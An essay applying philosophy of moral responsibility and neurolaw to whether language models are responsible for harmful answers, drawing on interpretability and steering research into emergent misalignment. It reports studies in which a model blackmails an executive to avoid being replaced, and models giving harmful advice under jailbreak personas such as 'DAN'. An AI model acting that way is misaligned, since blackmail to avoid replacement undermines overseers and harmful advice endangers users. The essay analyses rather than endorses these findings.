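Critics mostly attack step 2. The lawyer Clarence Darrow relied on a similar premise in 1924, when he defended Leopold and Loeb in a murder trial and told the court that one of them "did not make himself". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that people do make themselves, the way they plant gardens and build boats, with help and materials they did not make. Nobody can make anything from scratch, whether or not determinism is true, so it is fair to ask why responsibility should require it. Robert Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, adds that common sense is divided. Most people blame a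 cruel boss without asking how he became cruel, but soften a little when they hear about his childhood.

Strawson says in an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, that he is completely certain of his proof but cannot live with its conclusion from day to day. His difficulty is no objection to the proof, which is persuasive about the sort of responsibility that could justify hell. But the people at the meeting are deciding smaller matters, such as whether to reprimand an engineer, or whether the woman in hospital has a right to be angry with the company. Strawson would deny that even the reprimand is ultimately just, but somebody who thinks that no one could deserve eternal torment can still think that a careless engineer deserves a reprimand.

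### Frankfurt's case against the need for alternatives

Even if the consequence argument is sound, it shows only that the judge could not have done otherwise. The conclusion that he is not responsible also requires the premise that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Van Inwagen wrote in 1975 that almost all philosophers accepted something close to this premise, but Harry Frankfurt had attacked it in 1969.

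In a version of Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants another man, Jones, to burn down a barn. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will take control of Jones's brain and make him do it. Jones hates the farmer, so he decides to burn down the barn and does so. He could not have avoided burning it down, because Black would have made him do it. But Black did nothing, and it is hard to see why his presence should make Jones any less to blame.

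Frankfurt concluded that a lack of alternatives excuses people only when it is the only reason they acted as they did. Robert Kane and David Widerker, who are incompatibilists, have replied that Black needs some sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is to blame. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Philosophers have since built cleverer versions of the example but disagree about whether any avoids this objection.

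The example is useful even to people who are unsure about that, because it directs attention to how an act came about. If researchers found that the joke feature made the chatbot's answer inevitable, they would have shown that the chatbot had no alternative. Learning what the feature did would be more informative. For example, it might have kept the chatbot from representing the danger, or the chatbot might have represented the danger and joked anyway.

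### Resentment and the objective attitude

P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, thought both sides in the dispute about determinism had neglected how people treat one another. "Freedom and Resentment" begins with feelings such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which he called reactive attitudes because they are reactions to the good or ill will other people show. A woman whose neighbour's tree falls on her car in a storm will be upset. If she finds out he sawed through the trunk, she will resent him, although the damage is the same.

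People give up resentment for particular reasons, such as learning that the neighbour was cutting a branch and slipped, which is an excuse, or that he has severe dementia, which exempts him. Strawson calls the attitude people take towards someone who is exempt the objective attitude. Nobody gives up resentment merely because the sawing had causes. Pamela Hieronymi's book about Strawson's essay, *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, traces his central argument to the generality of determinism. He thought that because determinism would be true of everything, it could not show that the practice of holding people responsible is unjustified.

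Hieronymi recognises that it is hard to see how Strawson can stop there. A general discovery could undermine a general practice. If scientists found that everybody had been sleepwalking since birth, nobody would be to blame for anything, even though sleepwalking would be normal. So Strawson's argument works only if being caused is unlike sleepwalking. A compatibilist can reply that a person whose acts are fully caused may still understand and respond to what is going on around her, which a sleepwalker can't do.

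Strawson also noticed that people can temporarily take the objective attitude towards a normal adult, out of curiosity, for reasons of policy, or because they need a rest from dealing with him. Mechanistic explanation encourages this attitude. A researcher who strengthens and weakens a feature while watching a model's blackmail rate is not reasoning with the model, but that is because of the work she is doing. A surgeon who operates on a judge's brain sees him in much the same way, and the judge may return to work the following month, as answerable for his decisions as before.

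### Two brains in criminal law

Criminal lawyers have had the same dispute about defendants with abnormal brains. In *Actions Speak Louder than Images*, Morse describes a New York case, *People v. Weinstein* (1992). A 63-year-old businessman with no history of violence had a bitter argument with his wife. She scratched his face, and he strangled her and threw her from the window of their twelfth-storey apartment. Prosecutors charged him with murder. His doctors then found a large, benign cyst pressing on the front of his brain.

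The judge was prepared to let a jury see the brain scans but not to let experts testify that such cysts cause violence, because scientists had not established that they do. Weinstein then pleaded guilty to manslaughter, so no jury considered the evidence. The cyst may have had nothing to do with the killing. Even if it contributed, a jury would still have had to decide whether Weinstein understood what he was doing and could have controlled it.

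The Hook's *Pedophile fix* recounts the case of a Virginia schoolteacher, in which the evidence of causation was much stronger. In 2000 the man, who was about 40 and had no history of abnormal sexual urges, began to collect pornography, much of it showing children and adolescents. He made advances to his young stepdaughter, his wife called the police, and a court convicted him of child molestation. He failed a treatment programme because he kept asking people for sex. The day before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache and propositioned the nurses.

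A scan showed an egg-sized tumour pressing on the part of his right frontal lobe that helps restrain impulses. After surgeons removed it, the behaviour stopped, and he eventually went home to his wife and stepdaughter. About a year later the tumour partly grew back and he started collecting pornography again. A second operation stopped this.

This case is about as close to a steering experiment as medicine is likely to come. The behaviour appeared and disappeared with the tumour twice, which is good evidence that the tumour was a difference-making cause. It is less clear what the tumour did to him. One of his neurologists, Jeffrey Burns, thought it might have released urges he already had, and called him "totally unable to control his impulses". The other, Russell Swerdlow, said the man knew he was doing wrong. If both were right, the man could not plead ignorance, and any excuse had to rest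 on a loss of control.

The best evidence that he had lost self-control is that he misbehaved the day before his sentencing, in a building full of witnesses, when he had every reason not to. The scan helps to explain why he had lost control, and it gave his doctors reason to hope that surgery would restore it. If an equally large tumour had made him slightly more interested in pornography but left his self-control intact, it would have been just as much a cause of what he did, but a much weaker excuse for it.

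### Morse's error and Moore's objection

Stephen Morse, a professor of law and psychology, uses the term "fundamental psycholegal error" for the belief that causation, especially abnormal causation, is in itself an excuse. In *Avoiding Irrational NeuroLaw Exuberance*, Morse (2011) supports this with examples of abnormally caused behaviour that either needs no excuse or has none. In one, a man with paranoia, who is always looking out for enemies, spots a real attacker whom nobody else would have noticed and defends himself with reasonable force. His paranoia helped to cause his action, but he needs no excuse because he was right about the attacker. If his paranoia had made him imagine the attacker, he might have an insanity defence, because he would have lost touch with the facts.

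Another of Morse's examples is a man who molests a child although his sexual urges towards children are weak. The urges are abnormal and helped cause the crime, but he could easily have resisted them. Morse also denies that being predictable makes people less responsible for their behaviour. He cites research on people who lack a certain enzyme and were abused as children, a combination that makes them nine times as likely to behave antisocially. Before excusing any of them, he would want to know how the combination had affected them, for instance whether it had made them more impulsive or less rational.

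Courts do excuse people who lack the capacity to understand and act on good reasons, and people who act under compulsion. Morse distinguishes literal compulsion, in which the movement is a spasm and the person does not act at all, from acting with a gun to one's head. Someone under that threat acts intentionally, but the choice is so hard that it would be unfair to expect her to resist. Evidence about the brain can help show that a defendant was in one of these conditions, but it is usually less direct than evidence of what he did. Morse's analogy is a man who claims to have disabling back pain and whose spine looks dreadful on a scan. If he regularly exercises on a trampoline, the pain isn't disabling him.

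Internal evidence may be more useful for language models than Morse thinks it is for brains. After retraining, Dubiński and colleagues' models behaved well in one set of tests and badly in another, so behaviour alone can mislead. Researchers can also steer a model repeatedly on the same prompt, which no neurologist can do with a defendant. But this affects only how researchers might discover an incapacity, which they would still need to do.

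Michael Moore agrees with Morse that causation doesn't excuse, but thinks Morse hasn't shown it. Morse argues from existing legal practice: courts excuse people for insanity and duress, but never simply because their acts had causes. A hard determinist, who believes that determinism is true and rules out responsibility, can accept all of this and still conclude that the courts have been unjust for centuries, because their objection is to the practice itself. Moore thinks only a worked-out compatibilist moral philosophy can answer the hard determinist, and that Morse avoids giving one because he finds the subject "ferociously complex".

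A full theory would have to explain what it means that someone could have done otherwise. On the account Moore adapts from Donald Davidson, it means roughly that the person would have chosen differently if she had wanted to badly enough. This distinguishes a spasm, which no amount of wanting would stop, from an ordinary loss of temper. The account has trouble with a girl who is terrified of blond dogs. She would pick one up if she wanted to, but she is incapable of wanting to. So the theory also has to explain which wants a person is capable of having, and compatibilists do not agree on an explanation.

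Moore is right that Morse's examples would not persuade a hard determinist. Morse argues briefly that people had good reasons to create the practice of holding one another responsible, and that it need not match any ultimate metaphysical facts, but he leaves most of the argument to others. His examples do establish the narrower point, more useful here, that if hard determinists are right, they are right because of a general theory about causation and desert, and discovering a cyst or a feature adds nothing to their case.

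Moore also warns against defending responsibility by looking for gaps in the causes of behaviour. In 1962 the criminologist Sheldon Glueck credited the average responsible adult with a "free-choosing capacity" of 50 to 65%, and a psychopath with 30 to 45%. A similar idea about AI would make a model responsible for whatever part of its behaviour researchers had not yet explained. Nadaf's misaligned model would then be responsible for the harmful answers it still gave after the reckless-speaker directions were deleted, but only until researchers had a better method and could explain those answers too.

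### Mr Puppet

Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, accept Morse's account of legal doctrine. Courts ask whether a defendant was rational, and brain science is unlikely to show that people in general are not. But they think the public, on hearing about a defendant's damaged brain or terrible childhood, wants to know whether it was really him who committed the crime, as though he were separate from his brain and his past. In their view, most people are incompatibilists without knowing it, and support the law only because they have never had to look closely at how decisions come about.

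Greene and Cohen's main example is a man they call Mr Puppet. A scientist has chosen all his genes and scripted every important event of his life, including how long his mother let him cry, so that he will grow up to be a criminal. The method works 95% of the time, and it works on Mr Puppet, who murders somebody during a drug deal. He is as rational as any other murderer, so by the law's test he is fully responsible. Greene and Cohen expect most people to feel that this is unfair, because forces outside his control made him what he is. They point out that genes and surroundings made everybody else what they are too. The scientist's intentions make the story more sinister, but Mr Puppet has no less control over his character than other people have over theirs.

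Philosophers have argued for centuries that people aren't to blame for actions that were fully caused, without much effect on juries. Greene and Cohen predict that neuroscience will have more effect, because a physical demonstration is more convincing than an argument. They imagine somebody watching a film of her own brain as she chooses between soup and salad, with the neurons for each in different colours, and seeing the moment when activity in the salad neurons settles the choice. They think people who grow up with such films will stop asking whether a murderer truly deserves to suffer. They expect the law to keep punishing, but only to deter crime and contain dangerous people, and they would welcome this change.

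Morse replies by imagining a second man, Mr Puppet2, who has the same character as Mr Puppet but got it by accident. He agrees that the two are alike in every way that matters, but thinks that both are responsible if they are rational, and that the feeling that Mr Puppet is innocent is just the psycholegal error again. The comparison could equally be used to argue that Mr Puppet is guilty, and Greene and Cohen give no independent reason to start from his innocence instead of from the guilt of an ordinary murderer. Derk Pereboom uses similar cases to make a more careful argument.

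Fileva and Tresan (2015) observe in *Will Retributivism Die and Will Neuroscience Kill It?* that the case of Mr Puppet is a thought experiment and contains no neuroscience. Among the surveys they review, one by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues found that most students would hold a murderer responsible even in a deterministic universe. But when Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked in the abstract whether anybody in such a universe could be fully responsible, 86% said no. Fileva and Tresan suspect that the second answer reveals what people really think, and that those in the first survey were unwilling to let a murderer off, though they call the evidence inconclusive. They too expect people to lose their enthusiasm for retribution, but they think this will happen because compassion will extend to more people, much as racism declined without help from discoveries about the biology of race.

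Researchers have run sentencing experiments to test whether vivid explanations make people more lenient, but the answer would not settle whether leniency is right. People who watch a film of an abattoir may stop eating meat, and they may have good reason to, but the reason is what happens to the animals, and it was just as good before they saw the film. Kolber (2013), in *The Neurolaw Revolution*, thinks nobody has yet persuasively defended either Morse's position or Greene and Cohen's. He may well be right about the deeper question of desert, but Morse agrees with Greene and Cohen that, in law, a brain scan cannot by itself make a guilty person innocent.

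### The chatbot and the company again

Suppose two companies run identical copies of the chatbot. One company's researchers find the joke feature, while the other company never looks. Both copies give the same dangerous answer for the same reasons, because the feature was active in both from the start. So either both copies are responsible for the answer or neither is. An explanation reveals causes that were already there. Like a blood test on a driver suspected of being drunk, it can change what people ought to believe about responsibility without changing who is responsible.

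The speaker also cannot limit this argument to the chatbot. The engineer's brain, upbringing and deadline together caused her to include the humour forum, and similar causes led the manager to cut the safety review short. If being fully caused excuses an action, it excuses both of them. It also excuses burglars, any rival company that the speaker wants to sue, and the injured woman if she loses her temper and throws a brick through the company's window.

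A hard determinist might accept all that, but it would hardly help the company. Greene and Cohen reject the idea that people deserve punishment, but they would keep punishing because fines and prison sentences influence what people do. A company that expects to be punished for poisoning its customers has a reason to test its chatbot properly, whether or not anyone ultimately deserves punishment. Developers also have good reason to retrain a model that gives dangerous advice, even if it makes no sense to blame the model.

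A developer also could not make the chatbot responsible by raising its temperature, which makes its answers more random. Greene and Cohen make the same point about a diner whose choice of soup depends on random subatomic events. Robert Kane has a better proposal for human beings. He suggests that their reasons cause their choices without guaranteeing them. But then any control they have comes from those reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that the reasons themselves have earlier causes.

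A mechanistic explanation could support an excuse if it uncovered something more specific, as the schoolteacher's scan did. In Anthropic's experiments, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made a model more likely to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. If a human employee did this, a court would ask whether the threat was so great that a reasonably firm person would have given in. Losing a job is not nearly that serious, so her desperation would explain the blackmail but not excuse it. For a model, being replaced might be more like dying than losing a job, or it might be like nothing at all, and the experiments don't show which.

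Morse would dismiss the question of excuses for models. "Machines may cause harm, but they cannot do wrong," he wrote in 2011, because only agents who act intentionally and can respond to reasons are capable of wrongdoing. If language models are machines in this sense, they need no excuse. But Morse cannot base this conclusion on their behaviour being fully caused, since he believes human behaviour is fully caused too. He needs to show that neither beliefs and intentions nor anything with the same function are among the causes of what a model does.

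## Whether a lower-level explanation displaces the agent's reasons

A language model's weights and activations fix the probability of every token it might write next. A clerk who knew those numbers could in principle work out how likely the chatbot was to give its answer about the bucket, without using a word like "belief" or "aim". It is then hard to see what beliefs or aims could have contributed. If they contributed nothing, the answer was like a knee jerk. This would be bypassing, which is a much better excuse than causation alone.

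### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned the same worry into an argument about human minds. List and Menzies set it out roughly as follows in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. M is a mental state such as an intention, P is the brain state that realises it on a particular occasion, and B is a bodily movement.

1. Suppose M causes B.
2. M is not identical to P, because other brain states could have realised it, but M cannot change unless something physical changes too.
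3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For B, this is plausibly P.
4. If P is sufficient for B, no distinct state that depends on P in this way can also cause B.
5. So M does not cause B, which contradicts step 1.

Step 4 is the exclusion principle, which many philosophers have thought true by definition. Someone who identifies the intention with the brain state avoids the argument's conclusion, because there is then only one candidate cause. In a language model, M would be an aim and P would be the exact pattern of activations. Step 3 is even easier to defend for a model than for a brain, since researchers can record every multiplication.

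Humbach (2019), in *Neuroscience, Justice and the "Mental Causation" Fallacy*, makes a similar argument against criminal law. Courts punish people on the assumption that their intentions caused their acts. Humbach replies that neuroscientists have found unbroken sequences of neural events running from the senses to the muscles, leaving no role for intentions. People believe in mental causes mainly because they notice an intention just before they act, but one thing can come before another without causing it. Humbach also borrows the physicist Arthur Eddington's argument that a mind could hardly steer large groups of atoms without breaking the laws of physics. If intentions do nothing, they are harmless, and Humbach thinks it illogical to punish people for them. The state could still restrain dangerous people, but only as a regrettable necessity.

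Humbach's challenge to responsibility rests on the claim that neurons cause all of our behaviour and intentions cause none of it. This goes further than determinism, since an intention could be the inevitable result of earlier causes and still be a cause itself. Morse, Humbach's main opponent, agrees that responsibility could not survive if people's reasons played no part in what they did. The two disagree only about whether reasons do play a part.

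Humbach's case is strong against a mind that acts on the brain from outside, but weaker against an intention that consists in what the brain is doing. A traffic jam is just many cars standing close together, so it can make a commuter late without pushing any of them. An engineer who recorded every car's movements would find none that needed the jam as an extra cause, but the commuter would still be late because of it. If a language model has aims, they must be patterns in its activations, so Eddington's point about atoms does not count against them.

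### Causes that make a difference

List and Menzies reject the exclusion principle because a state can be sufficient for an effect without causing it. A man who takes contraceptive pills will not get pregnant, but the pills make no difference, since he would not have got pregnant anyway. On their account, F is a difference-making cause of G only if two conditionals are true:

1. F □→ G (if F were present, G would be present).
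2. not-F □→ not-G (if F were absent, G would be absent).

"A □→ B" means that, of the situations in which A holds, B holds in all those most like the actual one. Condition 1 rules out causes that are too vague, and condition 2 those that are too specific. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" fails condition 1, because 100 mg would not have cured her. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" fails condition 2, because 200 mg would also have cured her. "A dose of at least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

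Intentions can pass both conditions in the same way. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Very different sequences of individual firings can give the same average rate, so if one neuron had fired a moment later, the monkey would still have had the same intention and reached for the same target. The exact firing pattern therefore fails condition 2, while the intention passes both.

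To make the comparison explicit, suppose a toy version of the chatbot has three components that each register whether a question is a joke. If at least two are active, the chatbot treats the question as a joke and says that the products can go in the same bucket. Otherwise it gives a warning. All eight possible patterns of activity count as similar enough to compare. When the woman asks her question, only components 1 and 2 are active.

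| Candidate cause | If it were present, would the chatbot give the bad answer? | If it were absent, would the chatbot give a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot treats the question as a joke | Yes | Yes |
| Components 1 and 2 are active and 3 is not | Yes | Not always: all three might be active |
| Component 1 is active | Not always: it might be the only one | Not always: 2 and 3 might be active |

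The exact pattern was enough to produce the bad answer, but the coarser state of treating the question as a joke made the difference. The clerk's calculation would be correct in every detail but would not show which details mattered.

Sometimes the cause of behaviour is a lower-level state rather than a higher-level one. List and Menzies use Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red and is shown a crimson target. The pigeon pecks because the target is red. If it had learned to peck only at crimson, the cause would be that the target is crimson, and "it was red" would be too general an explanation. List and Menzies also prove that in some systems, states at both levels count as causes. So whether a model's aims or some lower-level detail caused an answer depends on the particular model, and researchers have to find out by experiment.

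Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that the two conditions still admit some causes that are too specific. Scientists put a crimson disc and a blue disc in a box, draw one at random and show it to Sophie, a pigeon who pecks only at red things. They draw the crimson disc and she pecks. If the disc had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. Its being crimson therefore meets both conditions. Jäger adds a requirement that excludes crimson, roughly because a disc of another shade of red would also have made her peck. The revised account keeps a version of the exclusion principle, but that version can exclude the microscopic state and leave the higher-level one as the cause.

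Jäger's example also illustrates a risk in experiments on models. Like the scientists with two discs, a researcher who compares the woman's prompt with only one alternative may attribute the model's behaviour to a detail that merely happened to differ.

Kim would reject the whole approach because he thinks that causing something means producing it, which takes more than a counterfactual link. Humbach follows him, and gives the example of a watch whose hands go round on sunny days if and only if the sun crosses the sky. The watch does not move the sun, but the approach does not imply that it does. The watch fails condition 2, since the sun would carry on if the watch stopped. List and Menzies add that neither Kim nor Elizabeth Anscombe, whose idea of causation Kim adopts, explains what production is.

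Production also seems the wrong notion of causation for responsibility. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer transfers no energy to him, yet people blame her because he would have lived if she had dived in. Courts similarly ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Bypassing is a serious excuse because it means the agent's reasons made no difference, and a complete list of neural firings or activations does not show that they made none.

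### List's case for free will in AI

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) applies this account of causation to machines. He thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And it must have causal control, meaning that its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

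List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether people need to treat it as a choosing agent to explain its behaviour well. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but List treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency rather than as agency itself.

It may seem that a program running on deterministic hardware never has alternative possibilities. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Let x be a complete microscopic state of the system, f(x) the state that must follow it, and m(x) the coarser description of x in terms of beliefs, goals and options. There can be two microscopic states such that

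m(x₁) = m(x₂) but m(f(x₁)) ≠ m(f(x₂)).

Two activation patterns can be the same at the level of the agent but lead to different acts. Suppose a chatbot has understood a woman's question and not yet settled on a warning or a joke. Some of the activation patterns that fit this description lead to a warning and others to a joke. Both options are therefore open at the agent's level, although each exact pattern leads to only one of them.

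An incompatibilist will object that the options look open only because the description leaves something out. A forecast based on temperature and pressure also leaves several kinds of weather open, but that doesn't make the weather free. List can answer that nobody needs to treat the weather as an agent. But then the openness contributes little to control, since it was never up to the chatbot which microscopic state it was in. List's view of what "could have done otherwise" means when people talk about agents is reasonable, but it won't persuade somebody who thinks that van Inwagen's judge was unable to raise his hand.

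The condition of causal control bears more directly on bypassing than the condition on alternatives does, and a system could meet it whether or not it had alternatives. Although the alternatives condition requires the agent's state to leave the act open and the control condition requires its intention to settle the act, the two are consistent if they apply at different times. The options are then open until the agent forms an intention, and the intention determines which one it takes.

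List would attribute free will to a system only where treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative, for instance because the system is too complex for other explanations to be practical. He thinks it unnecessary to call a chess computer an agent, because a simple rule that takes each board position to the next explains its play just as well as saying that it considers the legal moves and chooses the one with the highest score. The same goes for a thermostat.

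If a model had free will because nobody could explain it in other terms, as this last suggestion implies, it would lose its free will as interpretability methods improved. List can avoid this awkward consequence because he treats explanations as evidence of something real in the system. Whether a better explanation undermines the case for agency then depends on what it contains. If researchers replaced talk of a model's goals with a simple rule, as anybody can for the chess computer, they would show that the model never had much agency. If their explanation included states that represent goals and affect the output, it would confirm the model's agency by describing how that agency works.

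Meeting all three conditions would not be enough to make a model responsible for anything. List thinks great apes probably have free will in his sense, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility also requires. He does not claim that any present AI system meets his criteria.

### Keshet's argument from how models work

Keshet reaches a more negative conclusion, with an argument that applies to every present language model.

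1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can have commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take its acts as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take their acts as their own.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

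Intentionality is the property of being about something. When a person thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about a dog and means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer reading of 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet calls the thought's aboutness intrinsic and the reading's derived, and thinks that a model's words have only the derived kind.

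Keshet supports premise 4 largely by describing how the models use learned statistical patterns to turn input into output probabilities. Models that write out their reasoning do the same thing for longer, and choosing the most consistent of several drafts is another statistical selection.

This description cannot support the conclusion alone, because something similar is true of people. Humbach describes the brain as an input-output system that computes movements from sensory information, and acknowledges that some neural activity may be random. If being such a system ruled out commitments, nobody could make a promise. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis and that free will does not depend on indeterminism, and so cannot accept this result. A model whose states did mean something to it, and which took its answers as its own, would still turn tokens into probabilities,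 but premises 1 to 3 would give no reason to exempt it from responsibility.

The argument therefore depends on the separate claims about intrinsic meaning and ownership, as Keshet's replies to critics confirm. Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, and Keshet answers that playing the role does not make a state meaningful for the system. Keshet similarly replies to Dennett's followers that treating a model as if it had beliefs does not make the beliefs mean anything to it.

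Keshet bases the claim about meaning on John Searle, who argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could get their meaning from nothing but other symbols. Someone trying to learn Hungarian from only a Hungarian dictionary would have this problem. Keshet adds that training rewards a model for predicting text, not for saying what is true. But natural selection rewards animals for having offspring, and some still ended up with true beliefs because such beliefs are useful. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who make the same argument about models and think an accurate picture of the world may help them predict text. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened.

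Keshet could accept those findings and still deny that the neurons mean anything to the model. If "meaning something to the model" requires experience, discovering more features and circuits will not settle the question. If it requires only that the model uses a state to track the world and revises that state when it is wrong, researchers can look for that, and premise 4 becomes an empirical claim that may be false.

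The claim about ownership is easier to test. Keshet points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without treating either view as binding. People do this too, but someone who notices the inconsistency usually feels some pressure to choose between the views. Researchers could look for a state in a model that persists across subjects and creates similar pressure. Finding none would be better evidence for Keshet's conclusion than the fact that the model computes probabilities.

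### Aims and stray associations

Some mechanistic explanations support the claim that an answer expressed the model's aims, and others debunk it. Two hypothetical findings about the bucket case show the difference.

Suppose researchers find that the chatbot represented the mixture as poisonous and also represented an aim of making a beginner look foolish, as posters on the humour forum liked to do. When the researchers suppress the aim, the chatbot includes the warning again. When they reword the question or change the two products, it still misleads beginners, but only when it represents the mixture as dangerous. This explanation identifies a lower-level cause of the chatbot's answer without displacing the aim, because that cause is the aim as it exists inside the model.

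Suppose instead they find that one product's brand name often appeared in the training data just before the words "yes, go ahead". When they replace the name with another brand, the warning comes back. Nothing the chatbot represented about poison or about the woman affected its answer. In this case the answer bypassed whatever aims the chatbot has, and it would be a mistake to call the chatbot malicious. Similarly, if a man sets out for the beach on a Saturday and takes the exit for his office out of habit, that doesn't show that he wants to go to work.

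To tell the two kinds of explanation apart, researchers need to know what the state represents, whether the output depends on it in both directions, and whether it works together with what the model represents about the situation. The causal test alone is not enough. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty in one misaligned model, misaligned answers fell from 27.5% to about 1%. The feature affected the model's conduct, but it reflects a habit of politeness rather than an aim.

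A model's answer can still come from its aims when something arbitrary triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues' retrained models gave harmful advice again when a prompt asked for the answer as Python code. The request for code is no reason to give harmful advice, but it may have reactivated a state that represents harmful aims. Similarly, the smell of a bakery can make a man hungry by association alone, but he still buys the bun because he wants it.

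The "desperate" pattern in Anthropic's blackmail experiments is harder to classify, because human desperation sometimes works through a person's reasons, by making a threat seem more important, and sometimes overwhelms them. If strengthening the pattern increased blackmail only when blackmail could prevent the model's replacement, that would suggest the pattern works through the model's reasons. An increase even when the model had nothing to gain would suggest that the pattern overwhelms them.

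### Whose aims the persona features represent

The features behind emergent misalignment do not look like stray token associations. Wang and colleagues found that many of them stay active over long stretches of text, and that the words on which they are most active have no obvious connection with the concept they represent, whereas a feature for a brand name would be most active on words connected with the brand. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, which looks more like a change of aims than general damage.

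The causal evidence varies from model to model. The steering results for GPT-4o's toxic persona feature satisfy conditions 1 and 2 only roughly, because the conditions allow no exceptions and the experiments measured rates. In two of the models Vetter and colleagues studied, the strongest features did not meet condition 2, because subtracting them did not reliably stop the harmful answers.

Even good evidence that a model's harmful answers depend on a represented aim would not settle whether the aim is the model's own. A persona feature may represent the aims of a character the model is portraying, much as a novelist writing a murderer's dialogue keeps track of what the murderer wants. Those wants shape every line, but the lines do not show that the novelist wants to kill anyone. In that case, the harmful answers would depend on the character's aim and would not be attributable to the model.

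Several findings support this reading. Wang and colleagues interpret the toxic persona feature as representing a simulated character, and when they strengthened it, GPT-4o wrote in the style of a comic villain. Reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice sometimes mentioned playing "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a character that users invented to get round safety training. In Vetter and colleagues' largest model, the strongest feature produced a self-described "harmful assistant" who proposed cruel plans. The model sometimes added that these suggestions were hypothetical, so it seems to have kept some distance from the part in those cases.

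The comparison with a novelist works only if there is somebody besides the character. Before its harmful training, o3-mini often referred in its reasoning to its role as ChatGPT, so the helpful assistant may also be a part that the model plays. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant role rather than creating a new one. Consistent with this, they cut one model's misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% by strengthening a feature associated with claims to be an assistant. If every answer comes from some character, a defender of the model cannot attribute its good advice to the model itself and its bad advice to a role.

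A misaligned model can be described consistently in two ways. If the agent is whatever produces all the characters, one character's kindness or another's malice doesn't show what the agent values, and it may not value anything. If the agent is the assistant people deal with, its aims are those of the character that now fills that role, and harmful training has changed them. The second description seems better for a model that gives harmful answers to ordinary users in many kinds of conversation, because the answers aren't part of a performance and no other aims seem to limit them. An actor who plays a poisoner has aims of his own that keep the drink harmless, and if he served real poison, being in character would not excuse him.

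Researchers could test this more directly by looking for a state that represents the conversation as fiction. If removing that state stopped the harmful advice, the model would have been playing a part, and would have some other standard for what it tells people when it is not. If the advice continued, the portrayal would not be confined to fiction, and little would distinguish the character's aims from the model's own.

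## Whether the mechanism can respond to reasons

An act can express an agent's own aims and still come from a process that no reason could have changed. A man with a severe compulsion goes back to check the stove for the fortieth time because he wants to, but neither the thought of missing his train nor his wife's distress stops him. If a chatbot's harmful answers come from a process like that, the chatbot may have an excuse even if the aims behind them are its own.

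### Fischer and Ravizza's theory

*Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, makes responsibility depend on the kind of mechanism that produced the act. Fischer's *Precis of My Way* (2010) illustrates the idea with a driver who turns right on purpose. His steering has a hidden fault, so the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. The driver lacks what Fischer calls regulative control, the power to make the car go elsewhere, but he has guidance control because he steered the car where he meant it to go. If he had sent it to the right by sneezing, he would have had neither kind of control. Fischer thinks responsibility requires only guidance control, for much the same reason that Frankfurt thought Jones was to blame for the barn.

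By "mechanism" Fischer means only the way an act came about, such as ordinary deliberation, hypnosis or electrical stimulation of the brain. An agent has guidance control if the mechanism is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. That standard combines two capacities:

1. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and it must be regular. If the same kind of mechanism operated in other situations, the agent would recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that made sense to somebody who knew her values and beliefs.
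2. Reactivity is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises, and it need only be weak. In at least one possible situation where the same kind of mechanism operated and the agent had sufficient reason to act differently, she would do so for that reason.

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, use the example of Eric to explain why receptivity has to form a pattern. Eric thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket but sees nothing wrong with paying $1,001 or $5,000, so he can't have understood the one reason he recognised.

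Fischer and Ravizza set a much lower standard for reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece". They infer that a mechanism that reacts to one strong reason could have reacted to any other. Many philosophers doubt this, and Fischer says he could give it up without losing his main claims. Michael McKenna would require the agent to react in more than one possible situation.

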